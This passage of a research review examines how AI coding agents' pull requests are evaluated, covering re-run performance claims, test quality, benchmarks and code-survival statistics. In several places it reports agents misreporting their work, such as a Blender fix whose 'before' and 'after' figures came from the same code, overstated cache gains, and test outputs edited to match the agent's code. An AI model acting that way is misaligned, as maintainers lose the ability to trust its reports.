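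Some of the worst pull requests may also disappear. Raskin and colleagues found that seven of the pull requests they had collected were gone when they went to read them. GitHub plans to let administrators archive low-quality pull requests, which would hide them from the main list. If researchers can't retrieve archived pull requests, both agents and people will appear more successful than they were, and the group with more of its work archived will have its success overstated the most.

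Researchers can reduce these problems by recording when each project introduced a restriction and analyzing the periods before and after it separately. Within each period, they should compare agents' pull requests with human ones where the agent's user and the human author have the same standing in the project. They should also report how many pull requests were drafts and how many an automatic rule closed before anyone read them.

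### What filtering costs newcomers

Sorting pull requests by sender saves time because a maintainer can check an account's history faster than the code it submits. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software, past contributors, changes that other contributors have approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record elsewhere. He used to put new contributors first, but this left longtime contributors waiting weeks for a review.

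These rules also affect people who write their own code. Newcomers earn a maintainer's trust by getting work merged, but they now need some trust before a maintainer will look at their work. Lamb calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and expects motivated people to find a way through. GitHub is considering automatic exemptions from its limits based on signs such as an earlier merge or an older account, which a true beginner would lack.

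Many maintainers seem ready to accept that drawback. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people who work on open-source software which responses their projects would likely adopt. About 71% said they would probably close submissions with obvious warning signs without review, and 58% would use signals such as account age to pick out risky ones. Only 34% expected to recruit more people to help sort and review submissions, which would protect newcomers better but takes more work.

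Some of the harm is already visible. One mentor told a mailing list that their organization had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years, and another had stopped assigning issues. Contributors using AI were also taking the simple tasks that projects set aside for beginners. In the discussion Wasser reports, a maintainer recalled suspecting that a contributor was an agent, then learning that a person had written the work the night before.

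This also makes newcomers a less reliable baseline for agents. If projects merge fewer newcomers' pull requests because they distrust unfamiliar accounts, their merge rate falls even when their code is as good as before. An agent with an unchanged merge rate would then seem to be catching up.

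## Testing whether a change does what it claims

A maintainer can merge a change without running it, and a change can pass every test and still be wrong. A test runs the code on particular inputs and compares the result with an expected one, so passing it doesn't show whether the code works on other inputs. Some tests pass with or without the change. In the build tool Rsbuild, Copilot rewrote a function that finds the common parent of several file paths, and added a test requiring it to handle 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. According to *Merged, Not Measured*, the old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so it passes the test too.

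### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated build | The code compiles | Whether the change has any effect |
| Existing tests | Behavior that the project already tests still works | New behavior and untested behavior |
| Tests added with the change | The code does what its author expected on the chosen inputs | Mistakes in the author's understanding |
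| Independent tests | The code also does what someone else expected | Inputs that nobody thought of |
| Re-running the claimed result | The promised benefit appears under the conditions tried | Other conditions, and damage elsewhere |

Weaker checks, such as running a project's existing tests, can catch faults that stronger ones miss. An agent claimed that its fix to VibeTunnel, a tool for using a terminal in a web browser, sent fewer updates, and a re-run confirmed a 75% cut when updates came in bursts. But with a steady stream of updates, the display froze for four seconds. The re-run missed this fault, but one of the project's existing tests would have caught it, since it passed on the old code and failed on the new.

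A maintainer can learn more from the added tests by running them on the old code as well. If a test for a bug fix passes there, it doesn't reproduce the bug. This helps less with new features, since their tests nearly always fail on code that lacks the feature.

### Re-running claims about speed

Anyone can check a claim about speed by timing the old and new code on the same input. *Merged, Not Measured* did this for agents' performance fixes, which are meant to make software use less time, memory or similar resources. The researchers started with 71,677 pull requests by six agents in version 4 of AIDev. A text filter for wording such as "takes too long" narrowed these to 7,660. Language models judged 1,613 of those to be mainly meant to make the software more efficient. The researchers checked all 1,613 by hand and kept 1,262, from 582 repositories. Most of those they dropped were new features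 or restructurings that only mentioned performance.

Projects had merged 625 of the fixes, closed 480 without a merge and left 157 open. The researchers re-ran a sample of the rejected fixes and a sample of the merged ones, using different methods:

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| How they were chosen | At random, from those that reported a measurement | By hand, from 216 that changed a test |
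| Fixes run | 23 | 30 |
| Workload | One, usually built by an agent | Three sizes |
| Runs of each version | 3 | 12 at each size |
| Standard | At least half the claimed improvement | At least 5% faster, and any claimed number reached |
| Met the standard | 6 | 18 |
| Improved, but fell short | 4 | 3 |
| Failed | 13 | 9 |

The sample of rejected fixes began with 30, but three needed a live database and four belonged to Rust projects that were too large to build. A Claude agent ran the other 23 without knowing whether the projects had merged them. It used the workload named in the pull request, or else a test or benchmark that came with the fix. Sixteen of the 23 had none of these, so the agent built a workload itself.

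To state the standard exactly, let *c* be the claimed ratio of the old cost to the new one, and *m* the measured ratio. A claim held if:

*m* − 1 ≥ (*c* − 1) / 2

A fix described as making something three times as fast had to make it at least twice as fast. If the description gave no number, the fix had to make it at least 1.2 times as fast.

Of the 13 failures, six made the software slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the change its description promised. A fix to the query engine Opteryx made a query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. Another fix, to an add-on for the 3D program Blender, made a benchmark 57 times slower. Its pull request reported "before" and "after" measurements, but both came from the same version of the code.

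The researchers chose merged fixes that they could time without a network, a graphics card, a user interface or a database. They judged each fix at the largest workload and required a statistically clear difference. Nine of the 30 fixes failed, six because they fell below the 5% minimum improvement and three because they made the code slower. Ten of the 30 had claimed a specific improvement, and only four of those achieved it.

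The result often depended on the workload. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three workload sizes. In the library java-util, a new way of searching a list of keys was 9% slower with four keys, the number used in the pull request's own test, but 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys.

The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on both versions. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 merged fixes. In ten cases the difference was intended or harmless, but the other 14 fixes made undisclosed changes to what the software did. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different result in normal use. The java-util search could miss a key if the keys had been added in descending order. In another project, a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.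 None of the tests in the pull requests used the inputs that exposed these problems.

Those tests rarely checked the speed gain either. In 17 of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, the tests passed on it without changes. That is normal for tests of ordinary behavior, which a performance fix should not change. But only two of the 30 fixes had a test that failed on the old code because that code was too slow.

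### How far these results go

*Merged, Not Measured* warns against comparing 18 successes out of 30 with 6 out of 23 and concluding that maintainers recognize the fixes that work. The two samples differ in how the fixes were chosen, how often they ran and what counted as success.

Both samples are also small. Even if both had been random, 6 out of 23 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 13% to 46%, and 18 out of 30 with one of about 42% to 75%. The merged sample wasn't random and favored small, self-contained fixes, whose gains disappear easily, so its failure rate may be higher than that of merged fixes in general. Among the rejected fixes, the workload an agent built may not resemble the one the author had in mind, so some of the failed claims could be true in real use.

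Nobody re-ran human fixes in the same way, which is the most important gap in comparing agents with people. Performance fixes written by people also fail. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2016 study by Selakovic and Pradel of 98 JavaScript optimizations, 16% of which made the code slower on at least one JavaScript engine. That study used different projects and a different standard, so it can't provide a baseline for the agents' failures. A 2026 study by Peng and colleagues did compare the two groups, but only on whether a pull request described any validation. It found that 63.6% of human pull requests did, compared with 45.7% of agent pull requests.

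Reviewers seldom ask for the missing evidence, and requested a measurement in just 13 of the 480 rejected fixes. In one of these, submitted to a project that makes graphics add-ons for the game Skyrim, a reviewer asked Copilot what its new cache would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were much smaller than it had first described, and the pull request was closed within hours.

Without running a fix, a reviewer can also check its *deleted-line share*, the number of deleted lines divided by the number of changed lines. The share was 0.26 for merged fixes and 0.15 for rejected ones. The difference held for each of the three agents with the most fixes, and merged fixes had the higher share in 50 of the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes. A low share can mean that the agent built something new, such as a cache, when it could have removed the wasteful code. The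 difference is evidence about what maintainers accept, not about whether fixes with a high share are more likely to work.

### How often agents include tests

*An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that added or edited a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the rise came from a change in which agents were active. All the January pull requests were Devin's, and still only 34% of Devin's included test changes in July. Codex's rate rose from 31% in May, when it first appeared, to 58% in July.

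Haque and colleagues had no human group. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, compared 48,563 agent commits with 1.2 million others, all from 2025 and from projects with agent configuration files. Two other studies also allow some comparison:

| Study | Unit | Agents' share with test changes | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | Commits | 23% | 13% of all other commits |
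| *VeeReview* | Pull requests | 32.5% | 23.7% of matched human ones |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Performance fixes | 37% | 15% of human fixes in an earlier study |

Agents score higher in every row, but the pull requests in *VeeReview* give the fairest comparison because they are paired within the same repository. Counting commits favors agents. If a person commits code and its test separately, only half of those commits change a test, while an agent that commits both together scores 100%. The "other" commits can also include library updates by automation bots, which give little reason to change a test. In the third row, the human fixes came from 13 projects chosen for another study.

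Haque and colleagues found that later commits changed the original test files in 59% of Devin's pull requests with tests, but in only 4% of Codex's. Reviewers may have found more problems with Devin's tests, or Codex's users may have merged so quickly that nobody looked for problems.

### Tests that replace real code with stand-ins

When code uses a database or a web service, its tests often replace that component with a simple stand-in, called a *mock*. This makes the tests fast and repeatable, but passing them is good evidence that the code works only if the mock behaves like the real component. If the database later changes and the mock does not, the tests will keep passing even if the change breaks the software.

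A test that uses a mock can leave a change's effect on the real program untested, as happened in a pull request to the desktop program GitButler. The program fetched the user's name and email separately for each branch on the screen, so Copilot added a cache. The test read the name from the cache twice and checked that a mock of the settings service had received only one request. This confirmed that the cache worked, but the test never displayed a list of branches, so it couldn't show that the real screen made fewer requests. The maintainer closed the pull request because the program already had a system that could do the caching.

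Hora and Robbes searched for mocks by looking for names such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in new test code. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The gap was smaller within projects. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical shares were 27% for agents and 24% for everyone else, with a Cliff's delta of 0.002. In 179 repositories with more agent commits, the typical shares were 36% and 28%, with a delta of 0.25.

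Agents seem to use mocks somewhat more than humans, at least in projects that rely on them heavily. A mock is often the right choice, so finding out whether agents use too many would require reading the tests and judging whether the real component would have been practical to use. A maintainer who prefers real components can say so in the agent's instruction file, as Hora and Robbes recommend.

### An attempt to compare the evidence directly

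*VeeReview* tried to measure whether a pull request contains the right kind of evidence for its change. Dautovi and Wu matched 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same 741 repositories, opened within 90 days of each other and similar in size where possible. They looked for evidence at four levels, using a language model to judge three and a fixed rule for the fourth, unit tests, which check small pieces of code. The rule accepted either a new test or an existing test file with a related name.

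Agents left work unchecked less often than humans did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The table gives the share of pull requests with matching evidence, leaving out those where a level didn't apply. The last column adjusts for linked issues, included tests and size.

| Level | Agents | People | Difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement | 26.8% | 10.0% | +16.8 points | +6.8 points |
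| The whole system | 33.0% | 15.0% | +18.0 points | +10.7 points |
| Connections between parts | 28.0% | 11.7% | +16.3 points | +10.8 points |
| Unit tests (fixed rule) | 57.7% | 51.6% | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

Agents had a clear lead only at the levels that the language model judged. The model may have favored pull requests that presented their evidence well. Agents linked an issue in 29.7% of cases and people in 11.6%, which gave the model more evidence to find. Unit tests were judged by a rule that wording can't affect, and there the lead disappeared after adjustment. Adjusting for included tests may have removed part of a real lead, since the rule counts tests. But without that adjustment the lead was 3.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 7.1, so it could be zero.

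The method also failed a check that the researchers had set in advance. Two people labeled 25 of the pull requests by hand, and *VeeReview* had to agree with the final labels at least 80% of the time at each level. It agreed between 4% and 60% of the time. The two people barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.154, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers reran the system on the same pull requests, a quarter of its verdicts changed. The study is therefore poor evidence that agents check their work better than people, though it does suggest that a language model asked to compare the two groups may rate the agents higher for their neater paperwork.

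### When the same author writes the code and the tests

Suppose an issue asks for free shipping on orders over $50. An agent takes this to include an order of exactly $50, writes code that ships it free, and adds a test that expects the same. The test passes because the code and the test contain the same mistake. A tester who had read only the issue would probably write a test that expects a shipping charge at $50, and the agent's code would fail it.

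A person who writes both the code and its tests can make this mistake just as easily. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that tests in human pull requests can also be too strict for judging other solutions, because people wrote them to validate one specific change.

There are still reasons to trust an agent's tests less. A person who ran into a bug knows from experience what should have happened, while an agent often has only the issue and the existing code to work from. A large set of tests is also weaker evidence of care when it comes from an agent, which can write dozens in minutes.

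An agent can also change a test's expected output to match its code. Some projects store this output in files and compare new output with it. In the programming language Mochi, Codex changed the instructions that a program produces, and its only test change was to rename those instructions in six such files. People also update these files as a normal step after an intended change. But if an author copies in the new output without checking it, the test can no longer reveal an error. These and similar updates appeared in 52% of Codex's performance fixes that changed tests, mostly in Mochi, and in 19% of Copilot's.

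A maintainer can reduce the problem by having someone write a few tests based on the issue before they look at the code. A second agent can also write these tests, though if it is built on the same model as the first, it may misread the issue in the same way.

### Benchmarks that apply maintainers' standards

Tests written by someone else still miss things that maintainers care about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much they miss on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the benchmark. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They also reviewed 47 human patches that these projects had merged. The maintainers did not know who had written which patches.

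The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had already been merged once. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50% of the human level. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the issue.

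The correction is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The true human rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%, so an agent's rate of 34% would be between 43% and 63% of the human rate.

METR cautions against treating the study as a fair comparison between agents and people. The human patches had already been through review, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. They also couldn't run the projects' automated checks and may have recognized some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind the agents of late 2026.

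FrontierCode, a benchmark from Devin's developer Cognition, includes maintainers' standards in its scoring. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. An agent works alone on one issue, and the benchmark then checks its solution against hidden tests and a list of the maintainer's criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these criteria cover correct behavior, damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and the project's conventions.

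The tasks in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) are larger than those in version 1.1, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. At the benchmark's launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, compared with 53.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison.

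Fable's 49.1% is an average score across tasks, which isn't the share of its solutions that maintainers would merge. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and any other solution gets a weighted share of the points. An agent that did half the tasks perfectly and got zero on the rest would score 50%, and so would one that earned half the points on every task. The launch results have no human baseline.

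### What a controlled task adds and loses

Controlled tasks have advantages that repository data almost entirely lacks. Every agent starts from the same code and request, and every attempt counts, including those a developer would have discarded before opening a pull request. Researchers can also hide the tests and the author's identity, and repeat a task to see how consistent an agent is.

But a benchmark leaves out much of what makes an agent useful or risky in a real project. Nobody chooses suitable tasks for the agent, answers its questions, asks for corrections or has to maintain the result. Benchmark creators also need tasks whose success can be judged clearly, so they exclude vague requests and those a maintainer would refuse. Agents may also have seen public tasks and their solutions in training.

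A project can combine some of the advantages of both by testing its own recent pull requests. It should use the first version that each agent or person submitted, before reviewers improved it, to avoid the head start that the human patches had in METR's study. Someone who has seen only the issues can write the tests, and the maintainers can run them on the agents' and the humans' pull requests and re-measure any claimed speedup in the same way.

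## Following the code after it is merged

Some faults appear only when people use a change or build on it. Researchers use five measures to look for signs of these faults in a project's later commits, and each measure is prone to a different kind of error.

| Measure | What it counts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Commits that undo the change | The commit may undo something else in the same file |
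| Follow-up commits | Later commits to the same files | Busy files get more commits, whoever wrote the code |
| Line survival | Added lines that nobody has edited or deleted | Moving or reformatting a line can look like an edit |
| Corrective maintenance | Later edits that fix defects | The commit message may not give the real purpose |
| Traced bugs | Changes that introduced a bug someone later fixed | The search may lead to the wrong change |

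Counting later commits to whole files is the crudest way to follow merged code. Following individual lines is more informative, because most files change eventually. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed merged agent and human pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. With every pull request weighted equally, later commits touched 88% of the source files in human pull requests and 84% of those in agent ones, but changed only 35% of the lines that people had added and 28% of the lines that agents had added.

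### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

The usual method for tracing bugs is SZZ, named after the initials of its three inventors. Its basic version has four steps:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, usually from its message or a linked bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix edited or deleted.
3. For each line, use Git's "blame" command to find the last commit that changed it before the fix.
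4. Label that commit as the one that introduced the bug.

Suppose an agent writes a faulty shipping calculation in March, a developer re-indents the file in April, and a colleague corrects the calculation in May. The blame command leads from the May fix to the April commit, so SZZ attributes the bug to the developer, who only changed the spacing. If the fix only adds lines, such as a missing check, SZZ has nothing to trace. Tangled fixes also cause errors, because the second step collects lines unrelated to the bug.

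*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* gathers earlier estimates of how often such tools go wrong. Git has several methods for identifying the lines a commit changed, and switching between them alters SZZ's result for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. Tracing code by whole lines finds the commit that introduced a piece of code in 75% to 91% of cases, and tracing individual words and symbols raises this to between 94.5% and 99.2%.

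SZZ can only find bugs that someone has already fixed, so recent code and code that few people use will look clean. This gives agents an advantage if their code is newer than the human code in the study.

### Hazard ratios

Studies of line survival also have to allow for lines that have had little time to change. Suppose a study follows 100 lines, and ten change on their tenth day. The study ends before 40 of the others reach their sixtieth day, and five of the remaining 50 change on that day. The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* of 60-day survival multiplies the survival rates among the lines still under observation on each of those days, which gives 90/100 × 45/50, or 81%. Counting every line not seen to change as a survivor would give 85%, which is too high because 40 of those lines weren't observed for the full 60 days.

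Most studies compare agents with people using a *hazard ratio*. The hazard is the chance that a line nobody has changed yet will change today. The hazard ratio is the agents' hazard divided by the human one, so a ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer. If one in 1,000 unchanged human lines changes each day, the ratio has these effects:

| Hazard ratio | Unchanged agent lines that change each day | Agent lines changed after 180 days |
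|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 in 1,000 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 16.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 23.7% |

Real hazards rise and fall, so researchers usually estimate the ratio with a Cox model, which doesn't need a constant daily rate. When the comparison is within repositories, the model is:

agent hazard in repository *r* on day *t* = human hazard in repository *r* on day *t* × hazard ratio

Each repository has its own human hazard, so a project that rewrites everything quickly doesn't make its agents' code look fragile. But the model assumes that the ratio stays the same over time, which often isn't true. In the main analysis by Rahman and colleagues, the overall ratio was 0.83, but it changed with time since the merge. It was 1.01 in the first two weeks, so a study that stopped then would have found no difference. It fell to 0.85 from then until day 90, and to 0.65 afterwards.

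### Errors clustered by repository

A tool that reformats 5,000 lines in one commit produces 5,000 modifications from a single decision. Treating those lines as independent observations greatly overstates how much evidence they provide. *Clustering* the standard errors by repository avoids this by estimating uncertainty from how much results vary between repositories.

Clustering errors by repository can make an estimate much less certain. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* estimates a hazard ratio of 0.90 in one comparison of Devin's lines with human ones. Treating every line as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91, which looks like firm evidence that Devin's lines last longer. Clustering the errors widens the interval to 0.43 to 1.89, so Devin's lines could change at less than half the rate of human ones or at almost twice the rate.

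On the model's logarithmic scale, the standard error rose about 48-fold, from 0.008 to 0.38. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, so the roughly 466,000 lines in this comparison contain about as much information as 200 independent ones.

### Studies that disagree

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked lines of code in 182 repositories with steady agent use from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no clear overall difference in how often agents' and people's lines were modified (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But bug fixes changed agents' lines at 1.49 times the rate of people's lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). The absolute gap was small, since after 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

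The raw survival rates in the same data show the opposite, with 75.8% of agents' lines surviving and 65.6% of people's. But agents' lines were newer on average, so they had less time to change, and the raw rates combine projects with very different practices.

The ratio for any modification varied widely between projects. It was about 6% higher for each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, perhaps because review catches problems that would otherwise need work later. However, that share and five other project traits together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

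Human code lasted longer than agent code in a study by Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*. They took 1,560 commits from merged pull requests by each of five agents and the same number by people. They checked whether all the lines a commit had added were unchanged three days, one week and three weeks later. Nearly half of the human commits were intact after three days, and the share was lower for every agent at all three points. The differences were small, with Cliff's delta between −0.05 and −0.14.

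This measure favors small commits, because a commit fails if even one of its lines is edited. If every line had an independent 1% chance of changing, 82% of 20-line commits would survive intact, but only 55% of 60-line ones. Lines tend to change together, so the real effect is weaker, but it still puts agents that make large commits at a disadvantage. Popescu and colleagues also measured survival from an early commit in each pull request, usually the first, so some of the edits may be corrections that reviewers asked for before the merge. They didn't compare agents and people within the same repositories.

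Pham and Ghaleb report that among functions and classes that someone later removed, agents' had lasted a median of 3 days and people's 34 days. But these medians leave out everything that stayed in place. Only 7.3% of the agents' 7,338 functions and classes were removed, compared with 4.1% of people's 8,089. The 3-day median therefore covers about 540 functions and classes and doesn't measure how long the other 6,800 lasted.

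The method may also have missed many human edits. Pham and Ghaleb found later modifications to 3.4% of the new files in human pull requests and 14.4% of those in agent ones. Both are far below the shares of more than 80% that Rahman and colleagues found for source files. Differences in how the two studies selected files are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pham and Ghaleb probably looked for modifications only in other pull requests from the AIDev sample, which has five times as many by agents as by people. If so, the sample would contain a larger share of the later changes to agents' files than to people's, making agents' files seem to change more often.

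### What counts as a revert or a follow-up

Kraishan found large differences between agents in how often projects reverted their work within 90 days of the merge:

| Author | Reverted | Odds ratio compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| Human | 11.5% | – |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only the results for Codex and Devin were clearly different from the human result. But the method doesn't check what each revert undid. For every merged pull request, Kraishan took the file with the most changed lines, collected the commits that touched it over the next 90 days, and looked for messages that described a revert. If a project merges three pull requests in April that mainly change the same file, and someone reverts one of them in May, all three count as reverted.

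If a pull request counts as reverted whenever any later commit to the same file is a revert, pull requests to busy files will have high revert rates even when nothing is wrong with them. For example, if each later commit has a 1% chance of being a revert, a pull request followed by five commits has a 5% chance of counting as reverted, and one followed by 20 has an 18% chance. This method can also miss real failures, because developers often remove bad code without mentioning a revert.

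The Codex result has another weakness. Kraishan's human pull requests came from 810 repositories, which had received 9,750 agent pull requests in total. The revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 pull requests, so at least 45% of them came from other repositories, which may revert code less often than those 810.

Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, instead looked for reverting commits among the commits that make up each agent pull request, and found at least one in 2.66% of 33,580 pull requests. Codex again had the lowest rate, at 0.7%, but Copilot had the highest, at 7.6%. These reverts can include corrections made before the merge, so Copilot's rate may partly reflect the extra rounds of work that reviewers ask it for. The study had no human comparison group.

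Developers sometimes revert code that works. When Oukay and colleagues examined 500 reverting commits, functional errors accounted for 22.1% of the reasons, side effects and overengineering for 22.3%, code quality for 17.7%, and dependency problems for 12.5%.

Kraishan's measure of follow-up work is also hard to interpret. It divides the number of later commits to the most-changed file by the number of lines that the pull request changed:

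follow-ups per 100 lines = 100 × follow-up commits / changed lines

The median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. If each needs three follow-up commits, the formula gives 0.6 for Claude Code and 5.8 for people. The reported medians were close to these, at 0.5 and 5.3. Claude Code's apparent advantage therefore comes mostly from dividing by a larger number of lines. Before the division, Claude Code's files had only slightly fewer follow-up commits than people's, a difference that Kraishan classes as negligible.

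### One set of lines, 88 analyses

These studies used different projects and different methods, so their results alone can't show which of the two caused the disagreement. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, by the three researchers behind *Will It Survive?*, keeps the code fixed and varies the method. It starts with 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories before August 2025. The researchers varied nine choices:

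- how to follow a line through later commits
- which files to leave out
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- what counts as a modification
- how to classify the reason for it
- whether to compare within repositories or across all of them
- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who modified it

Some of these choices completely changed the estimate for Devin. The intervals in the table use clustered errors.

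| Method | Devin's hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
| By line, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| By line, only pull requests followed for at least eight months | 1.70 | 1.00–2.90 |
| By line, with third-party and generated files | 0.39 | 0.15–1.04 |
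| By line, within repositories | 1.06 | 0.41–2.08 |

One pull request, to the project pdfme, explains much of the variation. It added 36,537 lines, almost 42% of all Devin's lines in the study, and later commits changed only 4.8% of them. When every line counts equally, this pull request makes Devin's code look durable. The eight-month requirement happens to exclude it and 141 others, which nearly doubles the ratio. The longer follow-up contributed little to the increase, since the remaining pull requests had almost the same ratio after only five months.

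Third-party and generated files had an even larger effect, because projects replace them in bulk. Nearly all the lines in these files came from human pull requests, most of them from a single file. Including them raised the share of changed human lines from 25.0% to 46.5%, which made agents' code look far more stable by comparison.

To see how the choices act together, the researchers combined five sets of lines, three units, two definitions of a modification, and comparisons across or within repositories in every way their data allowed. This gave 44 analyses, or *specifications*, for each of two groups of agents, 88 in total. One group was Devin alone, and the other was Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers call the second group "human-supervised", though the data doesn't show how closely anyone supervised each change. A plot of all the results in order of size, called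 a *specification curve*, shows whether a conclusion depends on a particular method.

| Agents and comparison | Errors | Lasts longer | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, across repositories | Independent | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| | Clustered | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised, within repositories | Independent | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| | Clustered | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, across repositories | Independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
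| | Clustered | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | Independent | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| | Clustered | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Code from the supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 42 of the 44 specifications, and the difference was clear in 24 of them after clustering. When the researchers randomly shuffled the agent and human labels 500 times and repeated the analyses, less than 1% of the shuffles produced as many clear results in the agents' favor. The finding mainly concerns Copilot, the only one of the four agents with a clear difference of its own within repositories (hazard ratio 0.65, interval 0.46 to 0.95).

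For Devin, the conclusion depends on how the uncertainty is calculated. If lines are treated as independent, 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories suggest that its code changes sooner than people's. Clustering reduces this to three, which chance could easily produce. Comparisons within repositories never showed a clear difference, but only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code. The within-repository comparison could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's hazard was less than a third or more than three times the human hazard, so it can't show that the two are equal.

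The researchers also applied the methods of earlier studies to their own data. Following Popescu and colleagues, they pooled all repositories, but they tracked individual lines. After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged, compared with 81.8% of Claude Code's, 88.6% of Devin's and 96.1% of Copilot's. When they compared lines within the same repository, only Copilot's clearly differed from human lines, and Copilot's lasted longer. The differences in follow-up work that Kraishan reported also disappeared once the researchers accounted for the repository.

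Individual projects can differ sharply from these averages. In wandb/weave, later commits changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of people's. In lyqht/mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of people's. The agents had added only 30 lines to mini-qr, so a single edit could have caused most of that gap.

All these lines date from before August 2025, and agents probably wrote some of the lines counted as human. Together, the studies give little reason to think that people generally rewrote agents' code sooner than human code. They can't show whether the same is true of current agents.

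### Why the code changes, and who changes it

A bug fix is better evidence of a fault than an edit of unknown purpose, so Xia and Miller's ratio of 1.49 for corrective maintenance may be the most worrying result for agents. That ratio depends on sorting commits correctly by purpose. When *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* repeats the analysis on its own lines of code, the ratio is 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither differs clearly from 1.

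Keywords can mislead because programmers write "fix" for many reasons. A commit to lingo.dev with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" was the first to modify 128 lines written by Devin, and it left the code's structure unchanged in 111 of them. A keyword rule classified the commit as a defect fix, while two of the three language models classified it as an improvement to existing code.

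On 618 commits that a researcher had labeled by hand, the keyword rules reached a kappa of only 0.38, compared with about 0.7 for the language models. The kappa between two people was 0.68. After the models' mistakes were corrected for, defect fixes made up about 24% of the commits that modified existing code, whether that code came from supervised agents, Devin or humans.

This doesn't refute Xia and Miller. Their classifier, which combined rules with a language model, agreed closely with one researcher's labels for 100 commits (kappa 0.94). Their data also runs until May 2026, so agents and the ways people used them may have changed. An automated scan in their study, which didn't depend on commit messages, found 1.14 times as many security warnings per changed line of source code in agents' commits as in people's, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Agents' code may well have needed more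 fixes in those 182 projects, but it isn't clear that this holds elsewhere.

Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. Their model didn't adjust for the calendar month, so agents' share of the code and the proportion of corrective commits could both have risen over the year for unrelated reasons.

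Findings also differ on who does this maintenance. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' lines, while Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the modifications to such lines. Xia and Miller counted lines instead of commits, but that doesn't explain the gap, because agents' share is below 10% in the earlier data even when counted by lines. The difference may come from Xia and Miller's choice of projects with sustained agent use, or from their later data.

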